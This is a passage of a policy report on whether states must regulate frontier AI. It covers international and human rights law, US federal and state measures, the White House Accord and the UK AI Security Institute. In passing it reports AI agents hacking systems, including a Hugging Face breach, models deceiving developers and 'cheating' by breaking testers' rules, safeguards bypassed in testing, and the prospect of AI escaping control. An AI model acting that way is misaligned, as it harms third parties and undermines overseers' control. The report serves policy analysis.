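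Druzin and colleagues are also attracted to a much stronger rule, under which a developer would have to prove that a model is safe before selling it. They think this is logical because the developer holds most of the information, but they concede that the rule lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in Argentina's case over pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on a shared river.

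### Sunstein's objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because regulating, doing nothing and every option in between carry risks. John McGinnis, an American law professor, has applied this criticism to AI, arguing that governments should wait until they know more because the benefits of AI are certain while the danger of extinction is disputed.

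Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective" measures, meaning the cheapest way of reaching a chosen level of safety. It does not require states to show that this level of safety is worth its cost, as a cost-benefit test would. Druzin and colleagues add that Sunstein himself accepts precaution against possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. He calls this the Anti-Catastrophe Principle and recommends a large margin of safety.

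The reply about Sunstein answers critics who cite him as an opponent of all precaution. However, his exception covers only risks without a usable probability, and Druzin and colleagues also cite researchers who put the odds of extinction at 10% or higher. If those estimates are usable, an ordinary cost-benefit test applies. That might not hurt their case, since Shulman and Thornley calculated that cheap safety measures would probably pass such a test. If the estimates are worthless, Sunstein's exception applies, but a government then has little idea how much to spend on protection.

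The argument about cost-effectiveness also has a gap, because nobody can find the cheapest way to reach a goal without first choosing the goal. A government that wants to detect dangerous models would pay for testing, while one that wants no risk at all would ban the models. Each could call its choice cost-effective, and the Rio Declaration gives no way to decide between them.

### The right to life outside Europe

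More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to life in Article 6. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right is also part of customary law and therefore binds the remaining states. Like the European Convention, the Covenant binds states, not companies, so the case for regulating AI developers rests on positive obligations.

The Human Rights Committee's guidance on Article 6 is not binding, but it supports much of Druzin and colleagues' case. The Committee says that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies, endorses a precautionary approach to environmental harm, and lists disease among the threats that states must address. The European Court of Human Rights has similarly required states to protect people from mudslides. Druzin and colleagues conclude that the duty applies even to threats that no human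 directs, so it would cover an AI that had escaped human control. This seems right, because the duty exists to keep people alive, whatever endangers them.

Druzin and colleagues are less convincing about threats that lie years ahead. They cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which Torres Strait Islanders complained to the UN Human Rights Committee about sea-level rise expected to threaten their lives in 10 to 15 years. The Committee found violations of their rights to home, family life and culture, but not of their right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect or relocate them. A government accused of ignoring extinction risk could make the same argument. Druzin and colleagues would have to rely on their claim that humanity may get only one attempt at controlling advanced AI. People can watch the sea rise and respond, but they might not notice the last moment at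 which they could still control an AI.

Another difficulty is whether a state is responsible for harm to people abroad. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that a state can be responsible when activities on its territory cause significant damage to people in other countries. Druzin and colleagues apply this to AI. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let six young people in Portugal bring a climate complaint against 32 other states. A Colombian harmed by a model built in Brazil might therefore have a claim that a Portuguese person harmed by a model built in France would not.

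Druzin and colleagues chose human rights law partly because it already has tribunals and monitoring bodies that can hear complaints, but the most important states, the United States and China, are largely beyond their reach. The United States has joined the Covenant but does not let individuals take complaints against it to the Committee, and it has never accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. For both, the practical sanction is reputational damage, which Druzin and colleagues see as one of the strengths of human rights law.

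### Which rules a state would have to adopt

The duty they describe would require a state to keep assessing the risks of AI and to regulate how companies license, operate, secure and supervise it. They take these requirements from the European rulings on dangerous activities, including the Ümraniye case. They add a duty to investigate and prosecute when an AI system kills people but humanity survives. In their view, a developer who went ahead knowing that the system's effects were unpredictable would bear more responsibility rather than less.

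The argument leaves the form of regulation to other researchers. One state might require tests before release and reports of incidents, another might ban the training of models above a certain size, and both could claim to comply. Courts often impose duties without specifying how to fulfil them, but the judges in the Ümraniye case could point to Turkish regulations that already required gas extraction. No such standard exists for extinction risk, so a government could pass a weak law and claim to have done its duty. The obligation would be easiest to enforce against a state that had never assessed the risk.

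### The 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides legal disputes between states, addressed a similar problem when it issued an advisory opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change. The UN General Assembly had asked for the opinion in March 2023, and Vanuatu led the request. All fifteen judges agreed. The opinion is not binding, but *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on states' legal obligations*, by the law firm Freshfields, calls it an authoritative interpretation of international law.

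The judges found duties in the climate treaties, the law of the sea, human rights law and custom. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) explains that states are to be judged by a standard of due diligence because most of these duties concern conduct rather than results. The judges called the standard stringent because the possible harm is so great. They look at what a state could afford, what scientists had told it, and whether it followed international rules.

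The judges also said that a state may be responsible if it fails to pass the laws and regulations needed to limit private companies' emissions. It is not responsible for those emissions simply because the companies operate on its territory. By the same reasoning, a government would be responsible for failing to supervise an AI developer, but the developer's acts would not be treated as the government's.

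Some states argued that the customary duty to prevent environmental harm covers only direct damage across a border, such as a factory polluting a neighbour's river, and that climate change is different because it results from the combined emissions of the whole world. The ICJ rejected this argument and applied the duty to climate change. But it did not decide whether any particular state had broken the law, and it left questions about who caused which damage, and how to divide responsibility, for future cases.

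### How far the opinion carries over to AI

The duty not to harm other states is older than environmental law. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. A state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. The 2025 opinion traces the duty to prevent environmental harm back to this case.

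The comparison with Albania would be strong if a government's own testers reported that an AI model developed on its territory was attacking power companies in another country, and the government neither stopped the developer nor warned anyone. It would be much weaker if the government knew only that such an attack might happen one day. States disagree even about ordinary cyberattacks. France and the Netherlands say that due diligence binds states in cyberspace, while the United Kingdom said in 2021 that state practice did not yet support a specific rule.

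An injured state with a strong claim would still need a court that could hear it. The ICJ can decide a dispute only between states that have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given it.

A larger gap, as with the Swiss ruling, is the lack of an agreed goal for AI. The Paris Agreement of 2015 also requires each state to submit a plan for cutting emissions, so the judges could be specific about how hard a state must try. No treaty requires governments to submit plans for reducing AI risk. The nearest equivalent is the Council of Europe's AI convention, whose drafters deliberately kept its principles general.

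The evidence is also less settled for AI than for climate change. The ICJ observed that the date a state's duties under general international law began may depend on when scientists understood the causes of climate change well enough. Judges who took the same approach to AI would probably find a duty concerning cyberattacks, which models have already carried out, before one concerning extinction.

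The ICJ also stressed that it can state only existing law, not anticipate what lawmakers may decide. An opinion on AI would therefore have to rest mainly on custom and human rights. The human rights part of the climate opinion is the easiest to transfer to AI. The judges said that states may have to regulate private actors to protect people's rights from climate change, and that duty does not depend on a temperature target. They also used precaution to help interpret other rules. This supports Druzin and colleagues' argument, but they claim more for precaution than the opinion does.

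No UN body appears to have asked the ICJ for a similar opinion on AI. The General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the court any legal question, while UN agencies may ask only about matters within their own work. In 1996 the ICJ refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of nuclear weapons because it fell outside the agency's work. It did answer the General Assembly, and found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in treaties or custom. The judges split evenly, and on the president's casting vote they declined to say whether a state could use such weapons when its survival was at stake, although nobody in the case doubted that the weapons could kill on an enormous scale. If the judges gave an equally inconclusive answer about AI, governments that oppose regulation could cite it.

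### Arguments that do not depend on extinction

The UN human rights office has taken a less ambitious approach. On 18 June 2026 it published a report on what human rights law requires of states throughout the life of an AI system, from design to use. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office treats due diligence as a continuous process of identifying, preventing, reducing and accounting for harm. States must regulate developers, data brokers and infrastructure providers as well as the businesses that use AI. The office recommends mandatory human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of systems in use. Regulators should be able to investigate and enforce in higher-risk settings, and people should be able to contest a decision made with AI and have a human review it.

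The office also applies the precautionary principle, under which a state that cannot effectively reduce a system's risks should not deploy it, or should prohibit its use. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026) lists law enforcement, border management, welfare and the military as the areas where this matters most. In these areas the government is usually the one using AI, so it can comply by not buying a system or by switching it off. It is much harder for a government to apply the same rule to a frontier model that a private company has already released to millions of people. The office's recommendations are not binding, but they include a list of steps against which judges and campaigners can compare a state's conduct, which is missing from the work of Druzin and colleagues.

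The legal scholars Jose-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Ramona Vijeyarasa argue that inadequate regulation of AI may itself violate human rights law. Grabina (2023) summarises their reasoning in *International Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence, and the Challenge for the Pondering State*. Article 2 of the Covenant requires states to adopt whatever laws are necessary to give effect to the rights in it. A state must therefore consider whether its laws can prevent and remedy violations that involve AI, and fill any gaps. Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa set out eight questions for that review, including who monitors AI systems, whether the state should prohibit some uses before any harm occurs, and whether it is ready to cooperate with others against abuses it cannot police alone.

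One of their examples is a website that uses AI to put anyone's face into a pornographic video. The victims are mostly women. The harm is already happening and is well understood, so the case for state action does not depend on the precautionary principle.

A government can also fail to protect people by refusing to use AI, which complicates any simple duty to restrict it. Spanish authorities use a system called VioGén to estimate how much danger a victim of gender-based violence is in. Stefany González Escarramán was murdered by a former partner after she was refused a restraining order on the basis of a VioGén assessment, and in 2020 a Spanish court held that the state had to compensate her family. The system relied on traditional statistics. In tests, an AI version was more accurate, and Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa report that it could have given a better assessment to between 60,000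 and 90,000 of the 600,000 women in the database. The state would still have to supervise the AI version, because it could make mistakes and somebody could tamper with its data.

This argument is easier to defend than the one in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* because it doesn't depend on a view about extinction or the status of precaution. It also supports a less demanding duty. A government could review its laws, conclude that they are adequate, publish its reasons and take no further action. A critic would then have to show that the conclusion was unreasonable.

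The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has since moved closer to the position of Druzin and colleagues. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He called on the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on what AI should never be allowed to do. Those limits would be new law and would give courts some of the specific standards that the existing duties lack.

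## The United States, where the federal government chose self-regulation

In March 1984 Randy DeShaney beat his four-year-old son Joshua, leaving him with permanent brain damage. Social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, had received reports of abuse for two years, and one had noted Joshua's injuries during her visits, but they left him with his father. Joshua and his mother sued the county under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deprive anyone of life or liberty without due process of law. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected the claim six to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the amendment limits what a state may do to people and does not guarantee them any minimum level of safety. In Europe, by contrast, a state that knows or ought to know of a real risk to life must take reasonable steps against it, whoever creates the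 danger.

Rehnquist allowed an exception for people in state custody, because a prisoner cannot look after himself. He remarked that the county had not created the danger to Joshua, and many lower courts have since recognised a second exception for dangers that officials create or make worse. Neither exception covers a government that merely lets a company release an AI model.

Negligence law helps only a little. People can sue the federal government for the carelessness of its employees, but not for their policy judgements. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied that rule to aviation officials who had certified airliners after spot checks instead of full inspections, so relatives of people who died in a cabin fire could not recover. Victims of a weak federal AI testing scheme would probably lose for the same reason. Claimants do better where Congress has told an agency to act. In *Massachusetts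 v. EPA* (2007), the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could refuse to regulate greenhouse gases from cars only for reasons found in the Clean Air Act. Congress has passed no such statute for frontier AI, so Americans who want protection from frontier AI have to ask politicians for it.

### From the 2023 order to self-policing

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the revocation among its achievements and calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

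In July 2025 Trump published an AI Action Plan that told agencies to find and remove rules that slow AI development. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan applies mainly to the government, not to companies. The administration chose to deregulate even though the plan acknowledged that frontier models might help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. The plan assigned testing for such abilities to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American AI safety institute.

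The federal government then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state ones. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, responds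 that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. His legal argument is the stronger one, since an executive order is not a statute, but the pressure can still work. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based mostly on notices to consumers.

Federal officials became more worried about cyberattacks during 2026. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine frontier models before their release. On 4 August, about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, officials met the large developers to explain how it would work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the resulting rules, and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. Secrecy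 may be sensible for test questions that would help an attacker, but it is harder to justify for the rules themselves, because nobody outside the scheme can tell whether the government is asking enough of developers.

### The White House Accord

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that commits each company to four layers of control:

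1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

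The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. However, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore hire its own evaluator and agree with it on what to examine. None of the four layers obliges a company to publish an audit or delay a release when an audit goes badly.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump described it as morally binding. The accord may still have some legal effect. The FTC has long treated a broken public promise as a possible deception of consumers, so it could bring a case against a company that advertised audits and never held them. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable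 conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A plaintiff could cite the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the signatories themselves think it might make sense for lawmakers to write the four layers into law as AI develops.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies and announced some, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim" to have held a first meeting of its board committee. Outsiders can check companies against these dates, but the White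 House announced no penalty for missing them.

### What followed in Washington

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its name follows an order that tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. It has 120 days to report, until about February 2027. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), a sympathetic account by a conservative outlet, reports that at its first meeting the group asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

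The most important item in the group's charter may be a proposal to examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports this proposal and Clayton's remark that he looks to the risk-management models of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired. His comparison is a good one, but it is an argument against self-regulation. Listed companies also pay their own auditors. Congress, however, gave public bodies the power to set auditing standards, inspect the auditors and punish bad ones, and the accord has no equivalent.

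The FTC has enforcement powers and has started to use them. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, two weeks after it confirmed an investigation that began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, and officials also intend to question executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when agents they instruct in a cybersecurity test hack someone. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he is investigating two companies while helping to plan policy with them. Because the FTC's legal powers concern consumers, it can punish misleading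 claims about safety but cannot license models.

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. The closest bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In exchange, the June draft would have barred states from regulating these subjects for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan is rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive, but Obernolte has not agreed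 to the change.

Other proposals go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems.

The elections of November 2026 made such bills more likely to become law, but not certain to. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Trump can veto any bill it passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everybody votes. Democrats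 do not have enough seats to do this alone, so an AI law will need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

The administration has also begun to discuss AI risks with China. The two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the talks would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that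 no written statement includes the agreement. A working incident channel would be more useful to ordinary people than that promise, because it could give each government early warning of a danger that began in the other country.

### What the states did instead

California was the first state to pass a law aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Its SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a new model. All covered developers must report critical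 safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns, and it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers.

SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody at Hugging Face, so the law probably would not have required a report.

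New York's RAISE Act, as amended after negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators have taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the industry had asked for a veto. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety plans and incident reports but intends to bring it back.

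These laws reach well beyond their own states, since most American frontier developers have their headquarters in California and none is likely to give up the New York market. OpenAI has proposed turning recent and pending state laws into federal ones, which it calls "reverse federalism", as Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. But a state has no intelligence service to assess what a model can do in hostile hands, and it cannot negotiate with China. Fiefia accepts these limits. At a December debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he argued for leaving fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and catastrophic risks to the federal government.

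### Lawsuits as a substitute for rules

Even in a country without AI rules, courts can award damages for harm caused by AI. A person who sues for negligence must show that a company owed a duty of care, breached it and caused harm as a result. The prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to take precautions that no statute requires, and a lawsuit can force them to hand over documents.

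British Columbia's suit against OpenAI shows both uses. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. Months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged her account for conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. The province is suing over that failure, in one of 38 cases before a US federal court. According to CIVICUS Lens' *Without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company’s policies* (2026), the plaintiffs say that some employees recommended alerting the Canadian police and company leaders overruled them. OpenAI replies that the activity fell below its threshold for a referral at the time. It has since lowered the threshold, and it says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. British Columbia obtained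 the killer's chat logs only by suing.

The claim has a well-known American precedent in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Whether a chatbot company has a similar duty to strangers is an open question. If the plaintiffs win, American law will require a private company to protect people in circumstances where a county would be excused under *DeShaney*. A duty to report also has dangers, since people who write about violence may be writing a novel or describing a fear, and a company afraid of lawsuits might report them all.

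Courts can also hear claims about less dramatic harm. Nine states, including Florida, have sued OpenAI over alleged harm to young users and its claims about ChatGPT's safety. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a right to sue when AI agents hack someone, so that victims would not have to argue over whether a developer is responsible for actions its agents took on their own.

Liability works worst for the largest disasters. If a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. But a developer worth $1 trillion can't pay more than that, so its expected liability is only $1 billion, and it has a financial reason to take far too little care. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Lawsuits also take years and begin with an injury, whereas a rule about testing can apply before anyone is hurt.

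### The case for restraint

The administration argues that if American developers slow down and Chinese developers do not, Americans will face equally dangerous models that no American regulator can inspect, with weaker tools to defend themselves. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Someone who accepts the administration's argument can fully accept the government's duty to protect its citizens and conclude that it fulfils that duty by staying ahead of China in AI.

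Early rules may also be bad ones. Detailed requirements written in 2023 would have missed the agents of 2026, and a threshold based on computing power becomes less useful as companies learn to train strong models with less of it. Fifty sets of state rules would be worse still. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to figures from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that sum is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, also argues that small firms find it hardest to comply with conflicting laws.

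Finally, product liability, negligence, consumer protection and criminal law already apply to AI companies in the United States. Trump has said that AI is "almost completely good" but has "some bad elements" that people have to watch. On this view, existing law and company controls can deal with the bad elements while Congress learns more.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, agrees that existing law applies, but argued in an article after the accord that state and federal enforcers should immediately hold AI executives accountable for the hacking of Hugging Face and similar breaches. She compared the accord with Meta's efforts to govern itself from about 2018, which she believes were intended mainly to keep regulators away, and said jury trials had since shown that Meta hid evidence of harm to teenagers. She wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision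 and breaking up the largest AI companies. The first two proposals address the accord's main weaknesses. Breaking up the companies is less obviously a safety measure, because it would create more competitors, each with a reason to hurry.

The argument that competition with China weighs against regulation would be more convincing if the government had protected the American lead more carefully. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipments of its H200 chip to China. Competition is also a weak objection to small duties, because a requirement to report a breach within three days would not make the United States lose its lead.

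The cost argument has force against licensing schemes, bans and fifty different rulebooks, but little against making the accord compulsory, because the six companies have already agreed to bear the cost of complying with it. They also said the controls are critical whether or not the law requires them. A defender of the administration could answer that a voluntary standard is easier to revise than a statute, but Congress could write the four layers into law and let an agency update the details.

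### Neglect or considered inaction

The federal government knows about the dangers of AI. Its 2025 plan described the risks of cyberattacks and weapons, its task force is studying how to control models, and the FTC is collecting records of what went wrong. It also has more means to address these dangers than any other government, with a testing centre, a large budget and legal authority over most of the leading developers.

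The federal government has taken some action through voluntary testing, the accord, an investigation with subpoenas, and talks with China. The administration has also published its reasons for avoiding binding rules, and it reconsidered the question after the July breach. Its decision not to impose such rules is therefore a considered choice, at least on cyberattacks and weapons. This is less certain for loss of control. Trump has called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax, so he has not weighed that risk himself, though his science advisers have been asked to.

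The federal campaign against state laws is the hardest part of the record to defend. A government may reasonably wait to regulate, but this one is also trying to stop the states from acting, and it offers the public no binding protection in place of the laws it wants to remove. The secret rulebook is a smaller fault of the same kind, because it keeps people from judging the protection they have.

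Because of *DeShaney*, almost nobody can test any of this in court, but Congress can examine it, and Democrats have promised hearings on how companies disclose safety incidents. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The task force's report, due in about February, will be the next good evidence of whether the government is neglecting its duty. If the report rejects compulsory incident reporting and explains why, the administration will still have made a considered choice, though possibly a mistaken one. If it avoids the question, or the White House keeps it private, the charge of neglect will be much stronger.

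## The United Kingdom, where a promised AI law has not arrived

Unlike the Trump administration, British ministers have promised binding rules for AI developers. The Labour Party made the promise in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, which it won by a landslide, and limited it to the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. By early December 2026 its government had still not published a bill, though ministers continued to say they would legislate if necessary.

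### The bill that kept slipping

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also announced an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, but he did not want a law yet. A week earlier he had asked how anyone could write sensible laws about something that nobody fully understood. His government left AI to existing regulators, guided by a few shared principles. In February 2024 the government conceded that every country would eventually need legislation.

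In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, Labour undertook to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". According to *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, ministers were expected to have a draft bill ready at the end of 2024, but none appeared. They then signalled that a consultation would open in autumn 2025, but it did not. The planned bill also seems to have narrowed in the meantime. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness told an inquiry that the government meant it to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", so it would have done little about systems such as ChatGPT. By March 2026 the government had indicated that frontier AI needed an Act of Parliament, yet the Computer Weekly article expected the next King's Speech to leave one out.

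Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister later in 2026. The government's 7 September update on AI policy listed no frontier AI bill, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under the new prime minister that month. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported on 8 October that ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

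### What the institute can and cannot do

In February 2025 ministers renamed Sunak's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to stress threats to national security. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* describes voluntary agreements under which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let the institute's researchers examine their models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in August 2026 that Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

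The institute publishes many of its findings, and through them it has warned the government about the risks of AI. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried. It has also studied what it calls cheating, in which a model goes beyond the task its testers set or breaks a rule they gave it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that cheating could become more damaging and harder to detect as models improve, especially in cybersecurity.

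But the institute has no legal powers, as Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both the Commons and the Lords, pointed out in September 2026. The committee wrote in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that developers work with the institute voluntarily, and that no British regulator can test an AI system before release or block one that poses an unacceptable risk. If the institute found that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it could tell the developer, the minister and the public, but it could not order the developer to fix the model or keep it off the market.

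The institute also cannot require developers to let it see a model. During 2026 the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from examining the latest American models. The institute had resumed testing by 12 October, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that testing resumed after work with the developers and the US government. The developers had honoured their agreements until a foreign government stepped in, so a voluntary arrangement can fail even when the companies want it to work.

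Narayan had told the Joint Committee in February that he saw no reason to put the institute on a statutory footing, because its access to unreleased models was already unparalleled. He had a point, since a developer may tell a scientific partner things that its lawyers would keep from an inspector. But after the American block, access is no longer a good argument for leaving the institute as it is.

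Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. Such a law would not bind Washington, but it would give each developer a commercial reason to press for access. A developer might instead decide that the British market was not worth the trouble, and British users and hospitals would lose the model. Britain has more influence over companies based there. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, has its headquarters in London, so the government could regulate at least one frontier developer directly.

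### Thirteen regulators and no gap analysis

The Joint Committee spent about a year asking whether existing law protects people from AI. Its members questioned Google, Meta and Microsoft. On 4 February 2026 they heard from three regulators: Ofcom, which oversees communications and online safety; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

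The regulators wanted money and closer cooperation, not just more powers, and they warned that new powers alone would not prevent harm. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* records that the ICO did not consider the challenges to privacy "insurmountable under the current legislation". But all three regulators told the committee that they could not ban the use of a new AI product.

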